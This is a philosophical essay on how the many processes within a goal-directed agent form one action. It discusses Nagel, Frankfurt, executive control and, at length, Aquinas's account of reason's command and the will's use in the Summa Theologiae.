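# Hierarchical control and the unity of action in goal-directed agents

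## What is being asked, and the distinctions it needs

A goal-directed agent is a being that acts and whose behaviour tends toward some outcome. Every such being that anyone has studied consists of many processes, most of which run without any understanding of what the whole is doing. Theories of hierarchical control explain how these processes work as one by supposing that some process directs the others. Rival theories explain this without a directing process. Thomas Aquinas had a worked-out position in the thirteenth century, and the dispute continues in the philosophy of action, psychology, biology and robotics.

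A woman is making a pot of tea to give a visitor something hot to drink. She fills the kettle, switches it on, puts leaves in the pot and pours. Each step includes movements she could hardly describe, such as opening her fingers to roughly the width of the handle before they touch it. When steam touches her wrist, her arm jerks back before she has decided anything. Her pupils widen when a cloud darkens the window. Meanwhile, her stomach is digesting lunch. All of this happens in one person in the same ten minutes, but only some of it is part of making tea.

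When a woman makes tea, her grip, her memory of where the cups are and her sense of balance are subordinate processes, meaning parts, capacities or routines that contribute to what she does. A director would be a single structure or act that determines what those processes do and to what end. We cannot tell whether she has a director just by watching her.

### When behaviour has a goal

In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended an account of goal-directedness based on two marks, plasticity and persistence, which Bedau restates in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to prevent the outcome. The tea-maker's behaviour has both marks. If the kettle doesn't work, she boils water in a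 pan, and if the telephone interrupts her, she comes back and carries on.

Nagel's own example was the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, and together they keep the blood at about 90 per cent water whether the animal has been drinking or sweating. So the woman at the kettle contains goal-directed systems whose goals are not hers and may be unknown to her.

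A thermostat meets a weak version of the test. It shows persistence, because the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. It also shows plasticity as to starting points, because the room ends at twenty degrees whether it starts at twelve or seventeen. But it has no choice of routes to that temperature, so it can't heat the room if the boiler fails.

A marble in a bowl also seems to pass this test, since it rolls back when pushed in any direction. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding the requirement that the link between disturbance and correction come from the way the system is built and not merely from a law of nature. For example, if a steam engine is disconnected from its governor (the device with spinning arms that regulates its speed), any engine speed becomes compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the bowl is a structure too, since the marble no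 longer returns if the bowl is shattered.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that any test of outward behaviour can identify goal-directedness, because the same behaviour fits many different goals. He thinks the best candidate for a real feature common to goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. Without such a feature, embryos, migrating salmon and letter-writers may share nothing deeper than the impression they make on human observers. Nagel, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

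These are serious objections to persistence and plasticity as a theory of what goals are. The two marks are still the right place to start here as a description of behaviour, because they leave open what is going on inside. A definition that required a director would assume an answer to the main question. Even Okasha's inner representation falls well short of a director. The thermostat's setting arguably stands for twenty degrees, but it does not organise anything by itself.

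### Whose guidance it is

If systems inside a person can pursue goals that are not hers, a movement needs more than a goal to be her action. Harry Frankfurt's essay "The Problem of Action" (1978, reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About*, 1988) is the usual starting point for asking what else it needs. Frankfurt's answer is that the movements must be under the person's guidance while they occur. The essay opens by rejecting the popular view that an event counts as an action because of how it came about. Actions may well have causes, he says, but no particular kind of causal history is essential to them.

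Frankfurt's account of purposive behaviour, which Di Nucci (2013) quotes at length in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, is close to Nagel's persistence. The behaviour must be open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. Some independent mechanism stands ready to make them. But many processes that meet these conditions are not actions. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate, and something in her guides the change, but she does not. A theory of action must therefore explain both guidance and when the guidance is the agent's rather than that of "some local process going on within the agent's body", as Aguilar (2020) stresses in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*.

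Frankfurt uses the example of a spider to argue that an agent's own guidance need not involve thinking. A spider walking across the ground guides its legs. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler contrasts this with a jumping spider whose legs contract when it touches something toxic, a movement the spider does not guide. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. The difference between what a creature does and what merely happens to it is the same in spiders as in people. Since spiders neither intend nor deliberate, intention cannot explain the difference in either case.

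The step about intention is the most open to challenge, and a companion set of slides, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, challenges it. Portia, a genus of hunting spider, detours around obstacles while its prey is out of sight, and appears to have planned the route. But Okasha reports that experiments found the spider follows a simple rule, steering by the horizontal lines in its field of view. That case, at least, does not refute Frankfurt's premise. If the premise holds, guidance by a whole creature does not require reason, and if guidance needs a director, the director need not resemble an intellect.

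An agent can also guide something without intervening. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car coasts downhill at a speed and in a direction that suit him, so he never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. This makes directors harder to detect experimentally. A process might direct others for long stretches without correcting them, so the absence of corrections is weak evidence that there is no director.

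Some actions leave no room for correction. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley contrasts a leopard, which guides its attack from start to finish, with a frog, which shoots its tongue at a fly in one go. Kelley argues more broadly that goal-directedness and action don't match well in either direction. A sunflower growing toward the sun is goal-directed in a sense, but nothing it does is a success by its own standards. The frog's strike may be such a success, but it lacks the feedback that the term "goal-directed" suggests.

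Frankfurt's contrast between the agent and a local process raises a particular difficulty for directors. A director is itself a part of the agent, so it is unclear why direction by that part should count as direction by her when direction by the mechanism that controls her pupils does not. Aguilar calls a version of this difficulty the problem of the absent agent. When we list all the internal processes that produce a movement, the person seems to be missing.

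Buehler offers an answer drawn from psychology. Experiments on humans and other primates suggest that they have an executive system, which regulates more specialised systems such as memory, perception and movement. *Explicating agency* lists its four functions: it switches between tasks, keeps relevant information active, allocates processing resources and suppresses distractions. When a birdwatcher searches the treetops for a robin, she guides the shifts of her attention, and her executive system is at work in them. Buehler proposes that her guidance is this system's control of the shifts. When a loud bang draws her attention away, she does not guide the shift, and orienting mechanisms outside executive control explain it.

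He then goes further and conjectures that whenever any agent guides an act, some central structure unifies its capacities. The structure need not be psychological, and in primates he does not identify it with any one region of the brain. The evidence on attention supports the modest proposal but gives little support to the universal one, which also has to cover ants and sharks. Any attempt to find a part that *is* the agent also faces a standing objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports Alfred Mele's remark that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. An executive system is a better candidate than a desire, but it is still the woman who makes the tea, partly by means of that system.

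### Four orders under one name

Talk of a structure above other structures brings in the word "hierarchy", which covers at least four different things.

In a hierarchy of ends, people do one thing for the sake of another. The woman fills the kettle to boil water, and boils water to make tea. Aristotle gave the first classic statement of this idea in the opening chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Bridle-making falls under horsemanship, and horsemanship, along with every other military activity, falls under generalship. He calls the higher arts master arts and holds that their ends are more worth choosing than the lower ends, because people pursue the lower for the sake of the higher.

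A hierarchy of control is a causal relation in which one process sets the targets of another. When a person pours tea, one process sets where the spout should go, and lower-level processes work out how her elbow and wrist must move to get it there. Engineers build such hierarchies from control loops, which compare a measured value with a target and act on the difference. Control can also shift between processes, so that hearing guides her when the kettle whistles and sight guides her when she pours. An arrangement in which no process is permanently above all the others is called a heterarchy.

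Work or movement can easily serve someone's ends without being under their control, and the reverse is also possible. A bridle-maker may sell to cavalrymen he has never met, and his work serves theirs even though no general tells him where to put his stitches. A habit can also send the woman's hand to the sugar bowl weeks after she gave up sugar, in which case the habit controls the reach but the reach serves no end of hers.

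In a hierarchy of composition, parts make up wholes, as fingers are part of a hand and a hand is part of a body. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, use the example of a helium balloon drifting about a room. The balloon's movement determines where its atoms are on average, but each atom can go anywhere inside the balloon. So a whole can constrain its parts while leaving most of what they do undetermined. A woman's relation to her hand also differs from an officer's relation to a soldier, because the hand is part of her.

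Last, there is an order of time, in which long undertakings contain short ones. Plans for the afternoon include ten minutes of tea-making, which includes a grasp lasting under a second. Slower processes need not govern faster ones. Digestion lasts for hours but governs none of her movements at the kettle, and the reflex that saves her wrist overrides the plan even though it is over almost at once.

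People confuse these four because a single diagram can depict them all. A diagram with "make tea" at the top, "fill kettle" below it and "grasp handle" at the bottom is accurate as a list of purposes and as a list of durations, but it does not follow that anything in the nervous system of the person making tea has that shape.

### Two unities and three claims

"Unity" is also ambiguous. Unity of action makes many movements or acts count as one action, as when filling a kettle, boiling the water and pouring it count as making tea. (A related puzzle concerns single events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson took this to be one event under two descriptions, while Alvin Goldman held that one action generates another.) Unity of the agent makes many processes belong to one agent.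 The digestion of the person making tea belongs to her, but it is not part of making tea. One agent can perform two actions at once, such as stirring a pot and arguing on the telephone, and two agents carrying a heavy urn together are arguably performing one action. Explaining one kind of unity therefore does not automatically explain the other.

Writers on control often conflate three claims. The first is that a single director *can* unify an agent's subordinate processes. The second is that a goal-directed agent *must* have a director. The third, and boldest, is that unity of action *consists in* such direction, so that being one action is the same thing as coming from one directing source.

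These claims need different support. A single working example establishes that a director can unify the parts, and Buehler's executive system may be one, at least for attention. No number of examples establishes that an agent must have a director, and one clear case of goal-directed behaviour without a director refutes that claim. Even a proof that directors are indispensable would not settle what unity consists in. A beating heart is indispensable to making tea, but the unity of tea-making does not consist in the circulation of the blood. If one executive system directs both the stirring and the arguing of the woman on the telephone, then having one director is not enough to make one action. A defender of the bold claim has to say that the unity comes from one *act* of direction, toward one end, and then has to say how to count acts of direction.

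The field is divided among five positions. Aquinas holds that reason, moved by the will, commands the other powers as its instruments, and that the command and the commanded act form one human act. In modern theories of control hierarchies, higher processes set goals or targets for lower ones, which handle the details. A third view, which owes most to Anscombe, is that movements form one action because the agent does each for the sake of the next, whatever mechanism produces them. A fourth, common in robotics and the study of insects, is that coherent goal-directed behaviour can arise from local processes that respond to one another and to their surroundings, with nothing in charge. Finally, some theorists treat the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own goals, unified by the agreement they reach.

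Some of these accounts are compatible. An engineer who builds a robot with layered controllers has said nothing yet about what makes its movements one action. A philosopher who thinks the woman's reasons unify her tea-making can accept any wiring diagram that lets her act on those reasons. Conflicts arise when someone infers one kind of order from another, for instance by concluding that her brain contains a pyramid because her purposes form one.

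## Aquinas: why a command and the act it commands are one act

Thomas Aquinas wrote his fullest account of action around 1271, in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* that asks how people reach happiness through what they do. Two neighbouring questions deal with how one part of a person directs another. They are online in the English Dominicans' translation, as New Advent's *Question 16. Use, which is an act of the will* and New Advent's *Question 17. The acts commanded by the will*. Each question is divided into articles, in which Aquinas lists objections to his view, argues for it, and then answers the objections.

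Can Laurens Löwe explains in *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysics of the Human Act* (2021) that Aquinas calls the exercise of any power an act, so a fire heating a pan is an act. A *human* act is roughly what philosophers now call an intentional action, but the person must also do it freely.

### From wanting the nuts to striking the branch

A man sees ripe walnuts on a branch above his head, picks up a stick and knocks them down. (Aquinas's own example of using a thing is striking with a stick.)

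The man wants the nuts with his will, the power of wanting what reason presents as good. When he sets himself to get them by some means or other, his act of will is an intention. His reason then works out the means, a step Aquinas calls counsel. He could climb the tree, shake the trunk or hit the branch. His will may accept several of these, which Aquinas calls consent. Counsel ends when his reason judges that hitting the branch is the thing to do, and his will chooses it.

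Aquinas puts two more acts between the choice and the swing. First, reason commands the power that has to carry out the choice, here the motive power, which moves the limbs. Then the will uses that power, which means that it applies the power to its work. The swing of the arm and stick is the commanded act, and it belongs to the motive power.

Aquinas distinguishes command from use by how each relates to the act carried out. A command comes before the act that fulfils it, but use occurs together with the act of the thing used, since nobody uses a stick before doing something with it.

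The order of these stages shows which depends on which, and they need not be separate episodes in time. Aquinas says that a command "naturally" precedes its fulfilment and only sometimes precedes it in time. Enríquez Gómez and Montoya Camacho (2021), in *Imperio y causalidad en Tomás de Aquino*, likewise reject the idea that reason and will take turns. A man who has knocked down walnuts every autumn of his life may pick up the stick and swing without pausing.

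### Why reason commands, and by whose power

Aquinas holds that command belongs to reason. He considers the objection that it should belong to the will, since commands make things happen and the will moves the other powers to act. He answers that to command is to move someone *by telling him what to do*. This means ordering one thing to another, such as this blow to those nuts, and only reason can do that.

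But reason can express what to do in two ways, in the indicative ("This is what you should do") or in the imperative ("Do this"). Aquinas has to explain why the second moves a man to act, when he can think the first about the walnut branch all afternoon and do nothing.

His explanation is that the imperative borrows its force from the will. Among the powers of the soul, the will is the first mover where action is concerned. A second mover moves things only in virtue of the first, as the stick moves the branch only because the hand moves the stick. So when reason moves a limb by commanding, it does so by the power of the will. The earlier act of will is the choice, and its power, Aquinas says, continues in the act of reason that follows. Command is therefore an act of reason that presupposes an act of will. (Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit born in 1548, thought that no such act was needed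 after choice.)

Aquinas also allows two looser senses of "command" in his early commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theological textbook, which Enríquez Gómez and Montoya Camacho cite. In one, the will commands because commanding starts from the desire for the end, and that desire is in the will. In the other, any appetite commands if bodily movement follows directly on it, so a hungry dog's appetite commands its legs. Only the strict sense, which requires someone to put one thing in order toward another, matters for the argument about unity.

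Aquinas's account risks a regress. Reason commands because the will moves it, so each command requires the will to use reason. But use follows command, so this use of reason requires an earlier command. Aquinas accepts this, because reason and the will act on each other. He ends the series at the will's first act, which comes from nature or a higher cause rather than from reason's direction.

### What the saw does and what the carpenter does

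Aquinas says that the will is related to the powers it applies as a principal agent is to its instruments. He explains what an instrument is elsewhere in the *Summa*, in passages about God that use examples from carpentry.

In the article on whether creatures can create, also on New Advent, Aquinas uses the example of a saw. The saw cuts wood because of its own form, since it is hard and has teeth. It also produces the form of a bench, but only because a carpenter moves it, and the bench is the carpenter's proper effect. *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace*, on the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL) website, gives the same analysis of an axe and a couch. The axe's own action is cutting, which it owes to its sharpness. Its instrumental action is making a couch, which it owes to the craftsman's art. It does both at once, because it makes the couch *by* cutting.

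Aquinas identifies the principal cause by what the effect resembles. Fire makes things hot by its own heat, so the hot thing resembles the fire. A finished couch resembles the design in the craftsman's mind, not the axe used to make it.

The instrument still has to contribute something. If it did nothing by its own nature, Aquinas argues, the craftsman would have no reason to use it, and particular jobs would not need particular tools. He contrasts an instrument with a lead coin that, by the king's command, entitles the bearer to a hundred pounds. The coin is a sign of what the king wants and does nothing to bring about the payment, so any other token would have served.

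The man under the walnut tree uses a chain of instruments. Aquinas says that people apply external things to a task only through something within them, such as a power, a habit or a bodily organ. So the man's will applies his motive power, which moves his arm, which moves the stick. The arm contributes its joints and muscles, and the stick contributes its length and hardness. The man directs both toward the walnuts, since nothing in the nature of either does so.

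Aquinas's director therefore does not need to know how its instrument works. A carpenter can use a saw without understanding steel, and a person can use an arm without understanding muscles. The tea-maker's grip opens to the width of the kettle's handle without her attention. It could still be an instrument in this sense, provided that something moves it to serve her end.

It also bears on the difficulty about the absent agent, which is how direction by one part of a person can count as direction by the person. Aquinas says that we properly ascribe an action to the principal agent, as we ascribe building to the builder and not to his tools. If the will were the principal agent, this would make the difficulty worse, because the will would be doing the striking. But he also says that intellect and will work for all the powers, as the eye sees for the whole body, and that the *man* commands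 in so far as he has both intellect and will. "Reason commands" is then short for "the man commands by his reason". The act is therefore the man's, although this presupposes that the powers already belong to one man.

### The argument for one act

In article 4 of question 17, Aquinas asks whether a command and the commanded act are one act or two. His argument depends on two pairs of terms. Matter is what something consists of, and form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. A thing is one *simply* if it is one without qualification, and one *in a respect* if it is really many and counts as one only when considered in a certain way. The argument runs as follows.

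1. The same things can be distinct in one respect and one in another.
2. Things that are one in substance are one simply, even if they are many in a respect. Things that are distinct in substance and share only some accidental feature are many simply, and one in a respect.
3. A natural whole of matter and form is one simply. A man is one being, though he consists of soul and body and has many parts.
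4. In human acts, the act of a lower power is like matter and the act of a higher power is like form, in so far as the lower power acts in virtue of the higher power's moving it.
5. A commanded act is the act of a power that acts in this way.
6. So the command and the commanded act are one human act, as a whole is one though its parts are many.

Aquinas leaves the fifth step unstated because his account of command has already supplied it. His examples of things that are many without qualification are a heap of stones and a people. The stones in a heap lie next to one another but are still separate. A people is more unified, because its citizens are under a common order, but each remains a complete human being. Aquinas says both have unity "of composition or order".

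The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which has some appeal when we consider cases where the higher act is missing. A sleeper's arm may swing through exactly the same arc as the arm of the man under the tree. If we describe only the arc, we describe the matter of the act but leave open whether anyone is striking anything. On this view, the movement is a striking because the arm's power is at work under the man's direction.

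Still, the step is an analogy, and its weakness is that the second premise ties being one simply to being one in substance. A command and a swing of the arm are both things a substance does. In Aquinas's own scheme they are accidents rather than substances, and accidents have being only in a qualified way. The unity of a man therefore cannot carry over unchanged to his act. Aquinas can claim at most that command and movement are related *as* soul and body are, each incomplete as a human act without the other, whereas two stones are each complete.

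He also cites a remark from Aristotle's *Topics* that where one thing is by reason of another, there is only one. This adds little to the argument, because Aristotle is discussing how to count goods. His point is that recovering one's health and being healthy are not worth more together than health alone. If the remark were a general rule about what exists, smoke and fire would be one thing, since smoke exists by reason of fire.

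Aquinas considers three objections to his conclusion, and they are good ones.

Aquinas holds that when one power moves another, their acts are "in a way, one", because Aristotle's *Physics* teaches that the mover's act and the moved thing's act are the same act. This is his reply to the objection that a command and the act it commands must be distinct because they belong to different powers, reason and the motive power. He says that acts of different powers are distinct only when there is no order between the powers.

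Aquinas holds that a command and the act it commands form one whole, even though the command can occur without the act. A man may command his arm to swing and find that it has gone numb. Because things that can exist apart are distinct, Aquinas grants that the command and the act are different parts. But the parts of a man can also be separated, and they form one whole while they are together.

Aquinas holds that a command can come before the act it commands and still be one act with it, because one part of a whole may precede another. This answers the objection that what comes before is distinct from what comes after. His examples are the soul, which in a way precedes the body, and the heart, which precedes the other parts of the body.

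The last two replies show that separability and order do not rule out unity, but they do not show that the command and the act are one. A critic who thinks the command and the swing are simply two events, one causing the other, can accept everything Aquinas says about hearts and limbs. The argument that command and swing are one act has to come from the fourth step or from the principle in the first reply.

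### Only "in a way"?

Aquinas's phrase "in a way, one" seems to weaken his claim. He has just distinguished being one simply from being one in a respect, and "in a way" sounds like the second. If he means the second, the article proves very little, because a command and its fulfilment would have no more unity than a heap of stones.

I-II question 17 as a whole supports the opposite reading. In the same reply, Aquinas says that the acts of unconnected powers are "diverse simply" and contrasts them with those of moved powers. If the acts of moved powers are not diverse simply, then by the division he has just made they should be one simply and many in a respect. The other two replies treat the command and the act as parts of one whole, as he described a man but not a people. "In a way" can then be read as a reminder that the two acts still belong to two powers, so the phrase does not overturn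 the conclusion.

The principle behind it causes more trouble. Aristotle holds in the *Physics* that when one thing moves another, there is a single process, which we can describe from either end. The hand's pushing the stick and the stick's moving under the hand's push are one event. On this principle, the command and the commanded act would be identical. But in the body of the article Aquinas treats them as two parts of a whole, and a thing cannot be both of the two parts. Identity also fits the case poorly. The will's moving the arm may be the same process as the arm's moving under the will, but reason's command to strike is plainly a different event from the blow, since the command can occur without the blow.

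It seems better to base the conclusion that a command and the act it commands are one act on matter and form, and to take from the *Physics* only the more modest point that mover and moved are related. Löwe's interpretation goes in this direction, since he holds that a human act has two parts, an action and a passion (the exercise of a passive power).

### The officer's order and the soldier's shot

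In Article 3, Aquinas says that when someone gives a command, the will that then begins to use may be the commander's own or another person's. Suppose an officer shouts "Fire!" and a soldier shoots. The officer has commanded through his reason, by the power of his will, and the soldier has shot because of the command. If the act of a mover and the act of what it moves are one, the order and the shot should be one act. A general who orders ten thousand men to shoot would then share one act with all of them when they obey.

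Aristotle's principle doesn't rule out this result, because his own illustration involves two people. He says that teaching and learning are a single process, which takes place in the pupil. A good lesson may be one process in that sense without being one human act that teacher and pupil perform together.

Aquinas's argument in article 4 concerns a lower *power* that acts because a higher power moves it, and a soldier is not one of the officer's powers. Aquinas also used many men who form one people as his example of things that are many simply. By that standard, a platoon's volley has only unity of order. Enríquez Gómez and Montoya Camacho point to a parallel in *De unione Verbi*, a work on the union of divine and human natures in Christ. Aquinas says there that the acts of Socrates and Plato do not make a unity, but that acts of different powers can form one action when they come ultimately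 from one cause, the will.

The officer's command and the soldier's shot are two acts, even if the shot can be traced back to the officer's will, because the soldier's own will stands in between. He has to understand the order, and he can refuse it. If he obeys, he chooses to, commands his own finger and uses it. Aquinas elsewhere distinguishes an instrument in the strict sense, such as a saw, which has no source of movement in itself, from an instrument in a broad sense, which is moved by another but also moves itself. A soldier is at most an instrument in the broad sense. We also blame soldiers for shots they should have refused to fire, which would make no sense if the action belonged to the officer as building belongs to the builder.

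The case changes if the officer seizes the soldier's hand and presses his finger against the trigger. The finger is then like the saw, and the only human act is the officer's. A recruit drilled to fire on command before he has thought about it falls between these two cases. On this account, whether the act is his depends on whether his own will applied his finger to the trigger. That test is clear, even if the facts are hard to establish.

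So the argument does not make the order and the shot one act, because they come from different people. Direction turns several acts into one only when the powers involved belong to a single human being; otherwise it produces an organised group of acts. Aquinas is entitled to that restriction, because he thinks a man's soul makes him one being, even when he is asleep and commanding nothing. Article 4 takes the unity of an *agent* for granted, so it cannot help anyone who hopes to explain that unity by the presence of a director.

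### Whether the form is command or use

Aquinas frames article 4 as a question about command, and Enríquez Gómez and Montoya Camacho read it that way. On their reading, reason and will both contribute to the command, which is the formal element, and the commanded act is the material element. They liken the command to the soul of the free act.

In *The Hylomorphic Structure of the Human Act*, a chapter of his book, Löwe (2021) argues that use is the form of the human act. ("Hylomorphic" means composed of matter and form.) On his account, command specifies which power will carry out the choice. Use is the act of will that activates that power and sustains its exercise, and the commanded act is that exercise. Use is the form because it directs the movement to an end, and the end to which a person directs a human act determines what kind of act it is. A man who swings a stick at a branch may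 be getting walnuts, testing whether the branch is rotten or practising a stroke. These are different acts even if the swings match exactly. Elizabeth Anscombe would also look to the order of a person's purposes for what makes an action one.

An obvious weakness of this interpretation is that Aquinas never mentions use in the argument of article 4. But the argument's wording favours Löwe more than the article's title does. Aquinas says there that the act of the *first mover* is like a form in relation to the act of its instrument. Three articles earlier, he identified the will as the first mover among the powers and reason as the second. In question 16, he says that use belongs first and principally to the will as first mover, to reason as directing, and to the other powers as executing. He calls an act of will that moves the limbs "use".

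The soldier example gives another reason to prefer Löwe's reading. The officer gives the command, but the use belongs to the soldier. If the command were the form of the commanded act, the soldier's shot would get its form from the officer, and it would be hard to explain why the command and the shot are not one act. If use is the form, the shot gets its form from the soldier's own will.

Löwe still gives command a role. Colleen McCluskey, who reviewed the book in The Thomist (2022), describes command on his account as an *extrinsic* form. An extrinsic form shapes a thing from outside, as an architect's drawing shapes a house. An intrinsic form is like the arrangement of the bricks, which is in the house and lasts as long as the house does. Löwe also rejects two alternatives that do without matter and form. One treats a human act as a series of phases. The other identifies it with the act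 of use alone, which makes the swing of the stick a result of what the man does rather than part of it.

If Löwe is right, the directing that unifies an action is less like an order than the word "command" suggests, because an order can be over before the movement starts, while use continues for as long as the man is swinging. In this respect Aquinas comes close to Frankfurt, who holds that a person must be guiding a movement while it occurs, although Frankfurt would not require an act of will.

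### A form that takes no time

Treating use as the form raises a new problem, which Löwe takes up in the next chapter. In *The Ontology of Bodily Human Acts*, Löwe (2021) describes two differences between use and the bodily act that seem to rule out their being one thing. Use is immanent, meaning that it stays within the agent, while the bodily act is transeunt, meaning that it passes into something outside his body, as the man's blow passes into the branch. Use is also intrinsically instantaneous, whereas a swing takes time.

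Löwe argues that neither difference prevents them from forming one whole. The point about time depends on Aristotle's distinction between complete and incomplete acts. Building a house is incomplete until the house is built, whereas someone looking at a tree has already seen it and can go on looking. Use is like looking, because it can last but needs no stretch of time to be fully what it is. On Löwe's account, use is simultaneous with the commanded act and is temporal only *per accidens*, that is, because of something else it accompanies. The will applies the arm for as long as the arm is swinging, and the application is complete at every moment.

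That deals with duration fairly well. If "instantaneous" meant "over in an instant", use could not sustain anything, and the movement would lose its form before the stick reached the branch.

The difference of location is harder to explain. Löwe compares acts with material objects, whose form and matter also make one thing. For Aquinas, the soul is a principle of life and has no length or weight, yet nobody who accepts his account of living things concludes that a man is two beings. A form doesn't have to share the features of its matter. This is a fair reply on Aquinas's terms, but in a living body the form is in the matter it informs, whereas use remains in the will and the blow is in the branch. Someone who already doubts that an act can have a form will doubt it no less when the form and part of the matter are in different places.

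Acts of mind avoid that difficulty. When a person tries to recall a name, he uses his memory much as he uses his arm, but both the use and the remembering remain within him. McCluskey reports that for Löwe only the difference in duration remains in such cases. She asks whether, in purely intellectual thought, use and the act it commands are distinct enough to be two parts. She thinks they may be, since only use is an act of willing. She is more surprised that Löwe says nothing about the passions of the sensory appetite, such as anger or desire, which on Aquinas's view can affect how reason and will operate and so what a person does.

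Löwe concludes that Aquinas's view has advantages over contemporary theories but also a considerable downside. His final chapter discusses dualism and the conservation of energy, because Aquinas does not regard the will as the power of any bodily organ. On this view, when the man applies his arm to the stick, something that is not physical sets muscle and wood in motion. A reader who cannot accept this can still hold that one process applies another to an end throughout a movement, but will have to find something in the body that does the applying.

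## How far the command reaches, and who denied that there is one

In the last five articles of question 17 (New Advent translation), Aquinas considers which powers obey reason's command. He applies the same test to each. Reason commands through apprehension, that is, by grasping something as worth doing or avoiding, so it can direct a power only if that power responds to what a person perceives, imagines or understands.

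The limbs are readily subject to command. Aquinas quotes Augustine's remark that the hand obeys so readily that one can scarcely tell the obedience from the command. Digestion and growth are not subject to command, because they come from a "natural appetite" that follows no apprehension. The woman making tea can decide to eat lunch but not to digest it. One objection is that people blame gluttons, which suggests that nutrition is under our control. Aquinas replies that they blame the glutton's desire for food and what he does about it, not his digestion.

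The heart also doesn't move at reason's command. He thinks its beat follows simply from being alive and that every other bodily movement starts from it. He says the sexual organs don't move at reason's command either, though they stir when a person perceives or imagines something exciting. Following Aristotle, he explains that each of these two organs is like a separate animal because each is a source of life.

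Reason can command itself, within limits. A person can tell herself to pay attention, but she can't choose what she then sees to be true or whether to assent to first principles. Where the evidence leaves room for doubt, she can assent, dissent or suspend judgment. If the tea-maker looks in the cupboard and sees three cups, she can't command herself to believe there are four. If she only vaguely remembers that her visitor takes sugar, she can decline to rely on the memory.

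Reason can also command the will, since a person can judge that it would be good to want something. Augustine had complained that the mind orders itself to will and yet does not. Aquinas answers that such a command is imperfect, because opposing motives pull the person's reason in two directions. When the mind commands itself perfectly, it already wills. This answer has some content beyond defining "perfect" as "successful", because Aquinas names a cause of the failure, the opposing motives, which we could look for independently.

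### Slaves and free subjects

The passions are the hardest case. Anger, fear and bodily desire belong to what Aquinas calls the sensitive appetite, which responds to things as the senses and imagination present them. Unlike the will, it works through a bodily organ.

Suppose the visitor says something rude while the kettle is boiling, and the woman gets angry. She can't stop being angry at will, as she can put down a spoon. But she can remind herself that he has just lost his job, and the remark may then seem to come from misery rather than contempt. On Aquinas's account, reason has changed what imagination presents, and the appetite responds to the change. If she was already irritable from lack of sleep, the bodily condition that fed her anger is outside reason's command. If the anger flared up before she could think, it arose without any command, although she might have prevented it had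 she seen it coming.

Aquinas borrows a political comparison from Aristotle to describe reason's command over the passions. A master rules a slave despotically, but reason has only a "politic and royal supremacy" over the passions, like that of a ruler over free people, who are not wholly subject to command. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he explains that free subjects have something of their own with which to resist, while a slave has nothing. The limbs obey reason as a slave obeys a master, but the appetite can resist reason because sense and imagination can also move it.

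Comparing the hand to a slave overstates the master's control. A slave understands an order and may refuse it, and by Aquinas's own account of commands between people, the slave's own will has to carry it out. A healthy hand is therefore a better example of despotic rule than any slave.

Aquinas concedes that a power can be subordinate to reason and still have its own sources of movement. The passions, for example, can resist reason. A hierarchy of control therefore need not be one in which the top level determines everything below it. Some later theorists go further than Aquinas and describe a person as striking bargains among her parts.

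The concession also limits his account of unity of action. Command and commanded act are one human act because the lower power acts in virtue of being moved by the higher one. When the woman pours the tea calmly while still seething, her reason is not moving her anger. The anger is hers but is no part of pouring the tea, so something other than command must make the anger and the pouring belong to one woman.

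### Where commanding starts

Command also has an upper limit, because Aquinas ends the regress of commands at a first act of will that reason does not command. In article 9 he compares this to knowledge: people choose means because of an end they naturally desire, just as they derive conclusions from principles they naturally know. The tea-maker chose to boil water, and perhaps to be hospitable, but she did not choose to want what is good.

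This is a sensible way to stop the regress, and anyone who believes in an inner director needs something like it, because a director that could act only after directing itself to act could never begin. But it means that the agent's control rests on something she does not control. This doesn't trouble Aquinas, because he thinks God gave the will its inclination. Someone without that belief can make the same argument by appealing to evolution or upbringing instead.

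### The sheep's impulse

Aquinas concludes in article 2 that animals cannot command because, in his view, they have senses, appetites and limbs but no reason. When a sheep sees a wolf, it apprehends something harmful, its appetite moves it to escape, and its legs carry it off. The sheep's body is fit to obey, he says, but its soul cannot command because it cannot direct. The soul therefore moves the body without commanding it.

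The sheep's flight has both marks of goal-directed behaviour. It can start from anywhere in the field, and if a hedge blocks the way, the sheep goes round. So for Aquinas, behaviour can be goal-directed even when nothing inside the animal sets the goal and orders the movements towards it. The appetite comes closest, since it moves the legs, but it does not set the goal.

He still thinks the sheep's behaviour is directed. Animals, he writes, "are directed by another to act", and by "another" he means the author of their nature. His view is therefore good evidence that a believer in command can accept goals without an *internal* director, but poor support for the claim that direction is unnecessary.

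The sheep is also a convenient example. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, objects that its flight from a wolf is a mere reaction, and that the wolf's behavior is harder to explain. Wolves hunt in coordinated packs and distinguish prey from animals they should leave alone. Clark's nutcrackers, birds of the crow family, hide more than 30,000 pine seeds a year and recover many of them over six months. Some of their relatives hide food differently when a bird that steals is watching. "Instinct" does not adequately describe these behaviors.

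De Haan keeps Aquinas's distinction between humans and other animals but attributes more to the animals. On his account, a fully rational agent knows the end of her action, understands it *as* an end, and understands how her actions serve it. Other animals meet only the first condition. He argues that Aquinas, in his articles on animals, nonetheless attributes to them imperfect, non-rational counterparts of intention, choice, use and command.

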